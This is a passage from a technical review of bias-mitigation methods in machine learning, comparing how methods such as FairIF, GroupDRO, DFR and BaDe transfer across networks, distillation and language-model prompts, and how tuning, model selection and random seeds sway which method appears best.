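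For the ranking of methods, a suitable measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $k$ methods are ranked on two networks and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the methods rank in the same order on both networks, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. (When methods tie, $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between their ranks.) The ranking can stay the same even when the gains differ. If every method gained a tenth as much on the CNN as on the MLP and their order stayed the same, $\rho$ would still be 1.

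To measure inheritance, suppose we have a plain teacher and a debiased teacher, and train one student from each in exactly the same way. The share of the teacher's gain that the student inherits is

$$\frac{S(\text{student of debiased teacher})-S(\text{student of plain teacher})}{S(\text{debiased teacher})-S(\text{plain teacher})}$$

The students' own training must not include a mitigation method. Otherwise, their lack of bias could come from that method instead of the teacher.

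### Six methods on an MLP and two CNNs

Wang and colleagues tested six methods on an MLP, a CNN and LeNet, an early CNN design. One of the six is their own method, FairIF, which begins with plain training. It then estimates how the network's weights $\theta$ would change if training example $i$ counted slightly more. With $\epsilon_i$ as the extra weight on that example and $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the estimate is

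$$\Delta\theta\approx-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)\,\epsilon_i$$

FairIF uses this estimate, called an influence function, to predict how a set of example weights would affect the gaps between groups in true positive and true negative rates on a validation set with group labels. It then chooses weights that should close both gaps and retrains the network with them. Because the calculation uses the trained network's gradients, the same image can get different weights for an MLP and a CNN.

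The other methods include CFair and four not yet described. Domain-independent training gives each group its own classifier on top of shared features. ARL uses an adversary to put more weight on examples with high loss, without using group labels. Fair-SMOTE creates artificial examples until all combinations of group and label are equally common. The method called Influence also uses influence functions to weight examples, but it needs group labels for the training data.

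One training set was a version of CI-MNIST in which 85% of one class and 15% of the other had a blue background. The table shows each method's gain, which is the reduction in the mean equalized odds gap in percentage points.

| | MLP | CNN | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with plain training | 6.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Gain from CFair | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Gain from domain-independent training | −0.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
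| Gain from ARL | −2.0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Gain from Fair-SMOTE | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Gain from Influence | 2.8 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gain from FairIF | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

CFair, Fair-SMOTE and FairIF narrowed the gap on all three networks, while ARL widened it on all three. Influence had the largest gain on the MLP but did harm on both CNNs, while domain-independent training helped on both CNNs but did harm on the MLP.

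Even when a method helped on every network, its gain varied widely. FairIF removed 18% of the gap on the MLP, 91% on the CNN and 31% on LeNet. Switching from the MLP to LeNet with no mitigation method also reduced the gap more (to 2.6 points) than applying any of the six methods to the MLP (3.7 at best).

A ceiling effect cannot explain all of these differences. In another version of the dataset, 15% of the images in each class were red and the rest blue. The plain MLP and the plain CNN had almost the same accuracy gap between red and blue images, 1.10 and 1.09 points. CFair widened the gap to 1.75 points on the MLP and narrowed it to 0.23 on the CNN. Chance may account for part of this contrast, because it would typically move such a gap by about 0.4 points if the test set had 10,000 images, 1,500 of them red.

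Whether CFair helped the CNN also depends on the metric. When colour was correlated with the digit, CFair cut the CNN's equalized odds gap from 4.3 to 0.7 points but raised its accuracy gap from 0.6 to 2.8. An accuracy gap can't be larger than the mean equalized odds gap if both classes are equally common in each group, so the test images were probably skewed like the training images. That would help explain why the plain MLP scored 98% here but 81% on Reddy and colleagues' balanced test set, although Reddy and colleagues also used a slightly stronger correlation in training.

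### Older methods on a vision transformer

*Mitigating Bias in Visual Transformers via Targeted Alignment* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tests four existing methods on a vision transformer trained from scratch on CelebA. It also reports CNN results for one of them, DANN, which uses an adversary as LAFTR does.

They used two measures of bias, the mean equalized odds gap and the gap in balanced accuracy. A group's balanced accuracy is the average of its true positive and true negative rates. The table gives DANN's gains in percentage points.

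| Label and sensitive attribute | Measure | Gain on the CNN | Gain on the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair, gender | Equalized odds gap | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| Wavy hair, gender | Balanced accuracy gap | 0.69 | 2.74 |
| Smiling, high cheekbones | Equalized odds gap | −0.38 | 0.76 |
| Smiling, high cheekbones | Balanced accuracy gap | 0.84 | 5.60 |

For wavy hair, DANN's gain disappears on the transformer by one measure and quadruples by the other. The measures disagree because they combine the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate differently. If one group has the higher value for both rates, the equalized odds gap is half the sum of these two gaps and the balanced accuracy gap is half their difference, so we can recover each gap from the two published figures.

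On the transformer, DANN narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 31.9 to 29.1 points but widened the gap in false positive rates from 7.7 to 10.4. On the CNN, the same calculation shows both gaps narrowing, from 24.8 to 22.1 for true positive rates and from 8.6 to 7.4 for false positive rates, assuming that the larger gap is again the one in true positive rates. The balanced accuracy gap improves on the transformer even though the gap in false positive rates widens, so equalized odds is the better guide here.

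DANN also raised the transformer's balanced accuracy on wavy hair from 72.8% to 74.7%, but slightly lowered the CNN's. Sudhakar and colleagues added the adversary after the transformer had finished plain training, so the extra training may have contributed to the improvement. A fair control would continue plain training for the same amount of time.

Some methods cannot transfer to another architecture because they act on a component it lacks. For example, Sudhakar and colleagues designed TADeT for transformers, and it cannot be applied to a CNN because it changes the "queries" used in self-attention, which a CNN does not have. In self-attention, a patch draws most on the patches whose "keys" match its query. Sudhakar and colleagues found that average queries differed much more between groups than average keys did, so TADeT tries to make the two groups' queries alike.

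One part of TADeT, using a separate adversary for each class as CFair does, works on both architectures. On the smiling task, replacing DANN's single adversary with one per class lowered the equalized odds gap by a further 0.53 points on the CNN and 0.49 on the transformer. These improvements are small but similar. Even with the full TADeT method, the transformer had a larger equalized odds gap than the plain CNN in all three tasks tested.

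### One method on several encoders

A paper may test its own method on several encoders to show that it is robust, but the results measure transfer only if they also include plain training on each encoder. In *Backdoor for Debias*, Wu, He and colleagues (2023) present BaDe, a method that offsets a learned bias with an artificial one. They used it to train a classifier to predict the CelebA label "attractive", with gender as the sensitive attribute.

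| Encoder | Type | Equalized odds gap, plain training | Equalized odds gap, BaDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 25.83 | 2.79 |
| VGG16 | CNN | Not reported | 1.40 |
| Inception V4 | CNN | Not reported | 0.17 |
| ViT | Transformer | Not reported | 2.83 |
| Swin | Transformer | Not reported | 1.26 |

BaDe's gain on ResNet-18 is 23 points, but we can't calculate its gain on the other four encoders. The gap of 0.17 on Inception V4 could mean that BaDe helped more there than on ResNet-18, or that the plain network was less biased to begin with. The encoder comparison tests only BaDe, so we can't use it to rank methods either.

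Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained ResNets with FairIF and compared each with the same network trained without it, which makes their figures more useful. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, FairIF reduced the accuracy gap by 36% on ResNet-18, 21% on ResNet-34 and 9% on ResNet-50. On CelebA, the reductions were 24%, 10% and 29%. FairIF narrowed the gap in every case, but even within this one family of networks, the largest reduction on each dataset was three or four times the smallest, and the networks ranked differently on the two datasets.

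### The same prompt on different language models

Users of large language models often try to reduce bias by changing the prompt instead of the weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested such prompts on sentences that contain two occupations and a pronoun. The model had to choose which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation for a male pronoun than for a female one. The selection bias is the average absolute difference across occupations.

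Llama 3 8B had a selection bias of 27.8% with an ordinary prompt. One method prompts the model first with certain terms replaced by neutral placeholders, then again with the original terms. This reduced the bias to 5.7%. Two methods that prompt the model to explain or reconsider its answer raised the bias slightly, to between 29.0% and 29.6%.

To compare models, Sivakumar and colleagues used a different measure, the correlation across occupations between bias under a given prompt and bias in the model's raw next-word probabilities. One prompt stated reversed stereotypes as facts, such as that all drummers are women.

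| Model | Ordinary prompt | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The placeholder method changed the pattern of bias considerably in Llama 3 8B but hardly at all in the other models. Reversed stereotypes changed the pattern in every model except Falcon. A prompt's effect on one model is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another.

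However, these correlations do not measure gains. They measure what Sivakumar and colleagues call "bias transfer", meaning that a model's bias persists when someone prompts it. A prompt that halved the bias for every occupation would leave the correlation unchanged. In one test, giving Llama 3 8B a hundred examples that contradicted stereotypes reduced selection bias from 27.8% to 15.1%, yet the correlation was still 0.91. A strongly negative correlation isn't a success either, because it means the model now favours the opposite stereotypes.

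Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to these prompts. The four models rank in the same order on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, as they do in their response to reversed stereotypes. The order differs for the placeholder method, which changed the correlation much less in Llama 3 70B (46.7% on MMLU-Pro) than in Llama 3 8B (29.6%). All four models are far weaker than current ones.

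### Does the ranking of methods stay the same?

Wang and colleagues ran every method on every network in their CI-MNIST experiments, so transfer between networks can be calculated directly. Ranking the six methods by their mean equalized odds gap gives the following rank correlations.

| Pair of networks | Colour correlated with the digit | Red images rare in both classes |
|---|---|---|
| MLP and CNN | 0.09 | 0.24 |
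| MLP and LeNet | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| CNN and LeNet | 0.97 | −0.55 |

When colour is correlated with the digit, the methods rank almost identically on the two convolutional networks, but their ranking on the MLP is very different. This difference depends mostly on one method, Influence, which ranks first on the MLP and last on LeNet. Its five-rank gap contributes 25 of the 34 points in the sum of squared rank differences between those two models. Without Influence, the rank correlation between the MLP and LeNet rises from 0.03 to 0.80.

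When red images are rare, the rankings of the methods differ more between the two convolutional networks than between any other pair. This reversal probably means little. On LeNet, all six methods have gaps between 0.3 and 0.5 points, so much of their order depends on rounding. With only six methods, a rank correlation also has to reach about 0.89 before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared far more methods, although on tabular data. They tested 17, counting variants of the same method that target different metrics. They used seven types of model: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four fully connected neural networks. They defined eight tasks from five datasets about income, criminal records, credit, bank marketing and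 medical care, and ran each combination of method, model and task 50 times with different splits of the data.

Averaged over four fairness metrics, the methods significantly reduced bias in 46% of cases. To judge whether a reduction justified the lost performance, Chen and colleagues compared it with a deliberately crude baseline that replaces a growing share of a model's predictions with the most common class. This closes most gaps by making the predictions less accurate for everyone. A method achieved a "good trade-off" if it reduced bias with a smaller loss of performance than the baseline. Good trade-offs made up 39% of results with logistic regression but only 27% with the random forest, where methods more often improved performance while increasing bias.

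The best method overall, Fairway, had the best trade-off in 30% of scenarios. Each scenario combines a task, a model and a pair of metrics, so this figure doesn't measure how often the best method changes when only the model does. The results for each task are more informative, since only the model and the metrics vary within a task. With sex as the sensitive attribute, the most successful method was best in 20% of scenarios for predicting income and 77% for predicting reoffending, the lowest and highest shares among the tasks. In five of the eight tasks, one method was best in more than half of the scenarios.

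Within a task, the winning method was often fairly stable across models and metrics, but it usually changed between tasks. The method that won 77% of the scenarios in the reoffending task won none in the income or credit tasks. Two features of the study make the rankings look more stable than they might be elsewhere. Chen and colleagues treat all results that improve both fairness and performance as equally good, so several methods can share first place. Four of the seven models were similar neural networks with five hidden layers, and none of the seven was a CNN or a transformer.

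### Does a student inherit its teacher's lack of bias?

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output scores of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make a smaller version of a large model that takes less compute to run. If a student trained from an unbiased teacher were also unbiased, developers would need to debias only the large model.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested this with eight mitigation methods, including DFR. They used the language model families BERT and T5 and the image model families ResNet and ViT, each in five sizes, and ran every experiment with three random seeds. For images, they measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. For language, they used test sets of sentence pairs designed to defeat common shortcuts, such as assuming that two questions with mostly the same words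 mean the same thing.

On these difficult tests, students scored on average 7.3 points below their teachers, compared with 5.1 points on ordinary tests. Both figures include the effect of size, since most students were smaller than their teachers and would have done worse anyway. A better comparison is between two networks with the same size and mitigation method, one with a teacher and one without. On the difficult tests, their scores differed by only 0.7 points on average, so the teacher made almost no difference.

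For images, the network without a teacher had better worst-group accuracy in 13 of the 15 combinations of teacher and student size, by up to 7.5 points. A larger teacher did not reliably produce a better student, and inheritance worked best when teacher and student were close in size.

A likely reason for the failure is that a debiased teacher and a biased one give similar outputs on most of the training data. For example, both correctly classify a waterbird on water. Their outputs differ mainly on the few images where the shortcut fails, so the training data gives the student little information about what makes the debiased teacher different. Cheng and colleagues compared the networks' internal features, and their results fit this explanation. The students' layers resembled the corresponding layers of their teachers on ordinary data, but the middle and later layers diverged on the difficult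 tests.

The study can't show what share of a teacher's gain the student inherits, because the students' training also included the mitigation method. Cheng and colleagues narrowed the 7.3-point difference between teachers and students in three ways. Distilling in several steps, each to a slightly smaller network, reduced it to 5.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5. Better training data reduced it the most, to 5.4, but for images this meant balancing the groups, which is itself a mitigation method.

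With BaDe, Wu and colleagues showed that a student model can inherit debiasing from its teacher under more favourable conditions. They added a small red or blue square to each training photograph, with its colour linked to the label as strongly as gender was. The teacher learned both biases. They then gave the teacher each photograph with a square whose colour opposed the gender bias, while the student saw the same photograph without a square and learned to match the teacher's output.

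A student trained only to match these outputs had an equalized odds gap of 2.94 points, compared with 25.83 for plain training. The student had no other information about the labels, so its lower bias must have come from the teacher. Here the squares corrected the teacher's output on every photograph, not just the rare ones, which gave the student far more evidence.

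## How do tuning, model selection and random seeds decide which method wins?

The ranking of methods can change even when the data and the network stay the same. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and on a random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training images. Researchers also choose how many settings to try for each method and which trained model to report, and these two choices alone can determine which method wins.

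### The best of many runs

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as plain training. Every run of either has a true worst-group accuracy of 80%, but the measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A researcher runs plain training 5 times and the new method 100 times, then reports the best test score of each.

If $n$ independent scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the highest is

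$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n]=\mu+\sigma e_n,\qquad e_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The product $n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the density of the highest of $n$ scores, since any one of the $n$ runs can score $x$ while the others score less. The multiplier $e_n$ is 0 for one run, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

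Plain training would therefore reach 82.3% on average and the new method 85.0%, an apparent gain of 2.7 points. The new method would also win 95% of the time, because each of the 105 runs is equally likely to be the best and 100 of them use the new method.

Real settings do differ in quality, so a search finds something useful as well as something lucky. Let the true accuracy of the settings vary around 80% with a standard deviation $\sigma_q$ of 1 point, and let the noise in the validation score have a standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of 2 points. If the researcher picks the setting with the highest validation score, its expected true accuracy is

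$$\mu+e_n\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

| Settings tried | Validation score of the chosen model | Its expected score on new test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80.5% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| 100 | 85.6% | 81.1% |

A separate test set removes the inflation in the score, which is 4.5 points after 100 tries, but a method with 100 tries still beats an equally good one with 5 tries by 0.6 points because of the extra search. Choosing by test score, as Reddy and colleagues did for each metric separately, brings the inflation back, because the same noise then affects both the choice and the reported result.

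A method also gains an advantage if its tuning set resembles the test set. If a researcher tunes one method on balanced coloured digits and another on skewed ones, their scores can differ greatly even if both methods produced the same candidate models.

### Seven methods with one selection rule

In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) tried to compare methods on equal terms. They used the same network for every method on a given dataset and chose every setting by validation accuracy, averaged so that each group counted equally. They first searched the same 12 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for every method. They then searched each method's own settings, but the size of this second search differed between methods, so the tuning was still not fully equal.

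The seven methods included reweighting, GroupDRO and Learning from Failure (LfF). RUBi trains an extra branch to predict the label from the bias attribute, then gives less influence to examples this branch gets right. LNL uses an adversary to remove the attribute from the features, as LAFTR does. IRMv1 penalizes features that would need a different final layer in each group. Spectral decoupling penalizes large network outputs, which is meant to stop a few dominant features from crowding out the rest. Of the seven, only LfF and spectral decoupling train without labels for the bias.

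One of the datasets, Biased MNIST, was new. Each image is a 3 by 3 grid with the digit in one cell. Seven properties are linked to the digit: its colour and position, the background colour, the shape and colour of distracting objects in other cells, and the type and colour of a texture. In the training set, each property takes the value paired with the digit in 70% of images and one of nine other values in the rest. In the test set, it takes the paired value in 10% of images, so no property carries any information about the digit.

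Seven cues that each match the digit 70% of the time can together predict it almost as well as the single 99% cue in other coloured-digit datasets. If the cues vary independently, choosing the digit indicated by the most cues would be correct for about 98% of training images, and for about 97% with one cue removed. A method that neutralizes only the background colour therefore leaves the network with a shortcut nearly as good as before.

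The second dataset was CelebA, with blond hair as the label. The third was GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs, where some answers are much rarer than others. The scores below are sorted by accuracy on CelebA. Each score gives equal weight to every group or, for GQA-OOD, to common and rare answers.

| Method | CelebA | GQA-OOD | Biased MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 46.9% | 41.3% |
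| GroupDRO | 88.5% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Reweighting | 87.4% | 30.0% | 30.1% |
| RUBi | 87.2% | 24.1% | 38.9% |
| Plain training | 80.3% | 44.8% | 42.0% |
| IRMv1 | 79.8% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| LNL | 79.2% | 28.6% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 77.8% | 45.1% | 56.6% |

GroupDRO came second on CelebA and last on Biased MNIST, while LfF came last on CelebA and first on Biased MNIST. The large differences are hard to explain by chance, but small ones mean little because Shrestha and colleagues ran the experiments on CelebA and GQA-OOD only once and those on Biased MNIST three times.

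Shrestha and colleagues' first explanation for the failures is that the methods correct only labelled biases. On Biased MNIST, they labelled one property at a time and measured how much accuracy fell when a property did not match the digit. For reweighting, GroupDRO and RUBi, this drop was small for the labelled property and large for the unlabelled ones. The digit's position was an exception, with a drop of only 2.2 to 8.7 points, apparently because the CNN had trouble using position. Adding layers that supply each pixel's coordinates raised the drop to between 11.1 and 25.6 points, so the more capable network relied more on this bias.

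The accuracy of GroupDRO, RUBi and IRMv1 fell as the number of labelled bias properties rose from one to seven. Five properties with ten values each define 100,000 groups, more than the 70,000 images in MNIST, so most groups are empty or contain a single image.

The results on GQA-OOD depend even more on how the groups are defined. Each column in the next table uses a different definition.

| Method | 2 groups | 115 groups | 1,833 groups | 133,328 groups |
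|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 43.3% | 26.4% | 26.0% | 24.2% |
| GroupDRO | 46.9% | 10.8% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| RUBi | 44.1% | 5.6% | Not reported | 22.6% |
| LNL | 42.9% | 32.4% | Not reported | 10.7% |
| IRMv1 | 47.2% | 40.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

GroupDRO's overall score of 26.4% is the mean of its results under four definitions of the groups. Spectral decoupling has the highest average over the four definitions, but a user would choose one definition and get its result, not the average. When the two groups are common and rare answers, GroupDRO beats plain training by 2.1 points and IRMv1 scores highest. This definition has an advantage, however, because the test score is also computed from common and rare answers.

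To measure sensitivity to the tuning set, Shrestha and colleagues varied how much each group counts when choosing a model. With $p_g$ as the share of group $g$ in the training data, they selected by

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{accuracy}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

Each group counts in proportion to its size at $\alpha=1$, as in ordinary accuracy, and all groups count equally at $\alpha=0$. Blond men are 0.85% of the training images in CelebA. Their weight in the score is 0.02% at $\alpha=2$, about 0.9% at $\alpha=1$, 25% at $\alpha=0$ and 91% at $\alpha=-1$.

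Nine models were trained per method on CelebA, and one was picked for each of seven values of $\alpha$ between −1 and 2. Accuracy on blond men varied most across these values for reweighting, GroupDRO and RUBi, three of the four methods that had improved on plain training. Their gains therefore depend partly on a validation set in which blond men count for far more than their share. Accuracy varied least for LNL and IRMv1, but neither beat plain training.

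LfF was sensitive to the setting that controls how biased its helper network becomes. Nam and colleagues had fixed it at 0.7 without describing how they selected models. With that value, Shrestha and colleagues got 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else. A value of 0.1 gave the best balanced accuracy, but it was still lower than with plain training.

### Selecting a model without group labels

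All of this assumes that the validation set has group labels. Yang and colleagues tested what happens without them, in a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random settings, chose one using the validation set, and retrained with that setting on three seeds. Retraining helps show whether the setting was chosen only because of one lucky run.

Without group labels, the obvious rule is to choose the model with the highest overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tried choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels. They used these rules to decide when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy each rule lost compared with choosing by worst-group accuracy.

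| Dataset | Loss with overall accuracy | Loss with worst-class accuracy | Classes of unequal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 30.9 | 0.4 | Yes |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 19.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| CelebA (faces) | 18.6 | 5.0 | Yes |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 13.7 | 3.2 | Yes |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 5.1 | 0.9 | No |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.9 | 1.5 | No |

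Selecting models by overall accuracy lost 15.0 points on average, while selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 1.8. These losses varied greatly from model to model, so they can change the ranking of methods as well as their scores. With selection by overall accuracy, the standard deviation of the loss was 12 points on CelebA and 25 on CheXpert.

Yang and colleagues conclude that group labels in the validation set may be unnecessary if the selection rule is good. The last column suggests that selecting by worst-class accuracy helps mainly when classes are unequal. Compared with selecting by overall accuracy, it gained at least 10 points on all four datasets that they classify as having unequal classes, and at most 4.2 points on the other two. When one class is rare, a model can do poorly on it and still have high overall accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. The worst group often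 belongs to that rare class, as blond men do in CelebA.

Worst-class accuracy has no such advantage when a shortcut works equally well in every class. In the earlier choice between a colour-only rule and a network with 88% accuracy, the rule would still have the higher worst-class accuracy, because it scores 90% in both classes of the skewed validation set. Only group labels or a balanced validation set would reveal the difference between them.

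Missing group labels can also change what a method does under the same name. In the setting without any group labels, the benchmark applies group-based methods to classes instead, so "GroupDRO" raises the weight of the worst class. Mixup and LISA have identical scores on all 12 datasets in this setting, presumably because both train on blends of two examples and LISA differs only in using groups to choose which examples to blend.

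### Two validation images per group

Group labels help only if the validation set contains enough images from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods with too few such images. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with 8 from each rare group, and 200 validation images, with 2 from each rare group. They selected models by average accuracy over the four groups, so classifying one rare validation image differently changed the score by 12.5 percentage points.

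The comparison included DFR, GroupDRO and three methods based on explanations of what a network responds to. P-ClArC finds the direction in a layer's features that represents the misleading cue and removes it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on sensitivity to that direction. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's decision. A "teacher" judges whether each image's true class has changed too, and CFKD adds the images whose class hasn't changed to the training data.

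With only two validation images from a rare group, a long search is very likely to find a model that scores well on that group by chance. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender searched 13 positions in the network, two classes and two ways of finding the direction, which gives 52 combinations before counting further options. A biased model that classifies 30% of the rare group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If all 52 models had this accuracy and their results were independent, about five would get both images right by chance. The real results are not independent, since all the models come from the same starting network, but that doesn't make the two images more representative of the group.

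On one version of CelebA, P-ClArC's validation score was highest when it was applied to the first layer, but its test score was highest at the sixth. On Follicles, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, the selected P-ClArC model scored 76.6% on the test. Changing only how the direction was found would have raised this to 81.1%, enough to overtake GroupDRO and RR-ClArC in that comparison.

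For RR-ClArC, Delzer and Bender plotted the test scores of the 20 models with the best validation scores. Validation and test scores generally rose and fell together on simple synthetic images of squares, and also on smiling faces with a watermark as the misleading cue, as long as the group labels were correct. The relation disappeared when the labels came from SpRAy, a technique that groups images by which parts influenced the network. Of 30 non-smiling faces that SpRAy marked as having an opaque watermark, only 20% had one.

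The model selected for smiling faces then scored 57.0%, compared with 68.7% for the one trained and selected with correct labels. One of the other 19 candidates would have scored close to 68.7%, so the search had produced a good model that selection on the validation set missed. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, selecting by validation score was no better than choosing at random. The selected model scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

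These plots probably exaggerate the problem somewhat because they show only the 20 best validation scores. They leave out the models that were correctly rejected for low validation scores, and any relationship looks weaker over such a narrow range. A weak validation set can still separate bad settings from decent ones, even if it can't rank the decent ones.

GroupDRO and DFR used the same validation images but had few settings to tune, and Delzer and Bender suggest that this protected them from selecting settings that scored well only by chance. GroupDRO's results were among the most consistent in the study. By the calculation at the start of this section, trying fewer settings inflates the best validation score less, so the score should drop less on the test set.

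CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but it also had better information than the other methods. Its teacher, a network trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert and also supplied the score for choosing when to stop. The other methods had to rely on two images per rare group. CFKD may really be better, but this comparison can't separate the benefit of its generated images from the benefit of an unbiased teacher.

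### Should every method get the same settings?

Researchers usually make results comparable by adopting a common protocol. When a benchmark fixes the data, network and settings, authors can't choose them to favour their own work.

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) argue that training every method in the same setup can favour some of them. They reused the code of an earlier benchmark, which had used one training configuration per dataset. That benchmark ranked HSIC first, a method that penalizes statistical dependence between the network's output and the sensitive attribute. They kept the benchmark's seven methods and seven tabular datasets but trained each method in seven configurations, which varied the batch size (the number of examples per update), the learning rate and the layers of the MLP. They also tested each method at three strengths.

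On the Adult census data, HSIC had the best balance of accuracy and demographic parity in the original configuration. In other configurations, two simpler penalties did as well or better. One was DiffDP, which penalizes the demographic parity gap as GapReg does. With very large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train, and LAFTR and another adversarial method did best.

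Ganesh and colleagues attribute HSIC's good result to large batches, which HSIC needs because it estimates dependence by comparing pairs of examples within a batch. Most of the datasets in the earlier benchmark were large and used batches of 1,024 or more. On the two small datasets, which used batches of 32, HSIC was no longer the clear winner, but averaging over all datasets had hidden this. LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but well on the one with the fewest input features, perhaps because the benchmark's encoding of categories had inflated the number of input features in the others.

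When they kept only each method's best trade-offs across all configurations, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. They infer that one method sometimes looks better only because of the evaluation settings chosen, and that users should also consider other properties, such as training time. On a large census dataset, DiffDP trained in 6 minutes 50 seconds, almost as fast as plain training, while HSIC took over 10 minutes.

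A common protocol can give every method the same hyperparameter search instead of the same settings. Yang and colleagues did this with 16 random trials per method. Each method then runs with settings that suit it, and none gets extra tuning attempts. Shared settings aren't always harmful, though. On Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues found that the same learning rate and weight decay were best for all their methods.

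Ganesh and colleagues could reply that giving every method the same number of trials still leaves a choice of which range of settings to search. Methods also differ in how much of their range works. If a method does well in 20% of its range, 16 random trials have a 97% chance of finding a good setting. If it does well in only 2%, the chance is 28%. That is a real weakness for a user who can run only 16 trials, but it hardly matters to a company that can run a thousand.

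In their own comparison, Ganesh and colleagues picked the best trade-offs after training and describe no separate data for the selection, which favours methods whose results vary more. Suppose one method averages 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and another averages 78% with a standard deviation of 3. Over 21 runs (seven configurations at three strengths), the expected best score is 81.9% for the first and 83.7% for the second, so the worse method would appear better. A user could reproduce the high score if the variation came from the settings, but not if it came from seeds or a small test set.

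Their results are strong evidence against ranking methods by one fixed configuration. The evidence that no method is best after fair tuning is weaker and covers only MLPs on tabular data. A comparison meets their main objection if it searches equally for every method, uses separate data for selection and testing, and reports the size of the search and how the score changes with fewer trials.

### How many seeds does a difference need?

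Once the settings are fixed, runs with different seeds show how much of a difference is noise. For two methods with $n$ runs each, mean scores that differ by $d$, and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, a 95% confidence interval for the true difference is

$$d\ \pm\ t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

The multiplier $t$ is about 2 with many runs but much larger with only a few, because a few runs also give a poor estimate of the noise.

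In the setting without group labels, Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 69.1% for plain training and 73.1% for GroupDRO, with standard deviations over three seeds of 4.7 and 0.4 points. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(4.7^2+0.4^2)/3}\approx2.7$ points. Nearly all the noise comes from the three plain training runs, which leaves about two degrees of freedom and a critical $t$ value of about 4.3. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is therefore 4.0 ± 11.7 points, or from −7.7 to 15.7, so GroupDRO could be much better than plain training or considerably worse.

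DFR scored 89.0% on the same test, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its lead over plain training is 19.9 points, with an interval from about 8 to 32. Three seeds are enough to establish that DFR helps here, but not to estimate the gain precisely.

For planning, suppose both methods have a standard deviation of $s$ and the true difference is $\delta$. To detect it with a probability of 80% at the usual 5% level, each method needs roughly

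$$n\approx16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs, plus one or two when the result is small. A difference twice as large as the standard deviation needs 6 runs per method. A difference equal to it needs 17, and one half as large needs 64. With the standard deviations of the Waterbirds example, detecting a true difference of 4 points would take about 13 runs of each method. Starting both methods from the same seed and analysing the differences pair by pair can reduce the number, but only if a seed that is good for one method also tends to be good for the other.

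More seeds do not compensate for a small test set, because every run is scored on the same images. In one of the CelebA tests by Delzer and Bender, the rarest group had 165 images. The uncorrected network scored 38.2% on this group and GroupDRO scored 39.4%, which is 63 and 65 correct images. Another sample of 165 faces would typically change either score by almost 4 points. McNemar's test is suitable for comparing two trained models on the same images. It ignores the images that both models get right or both get wrong, and tests whether one model is right on more of the remaining images than chance would explain.

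### Several methods on several datasets

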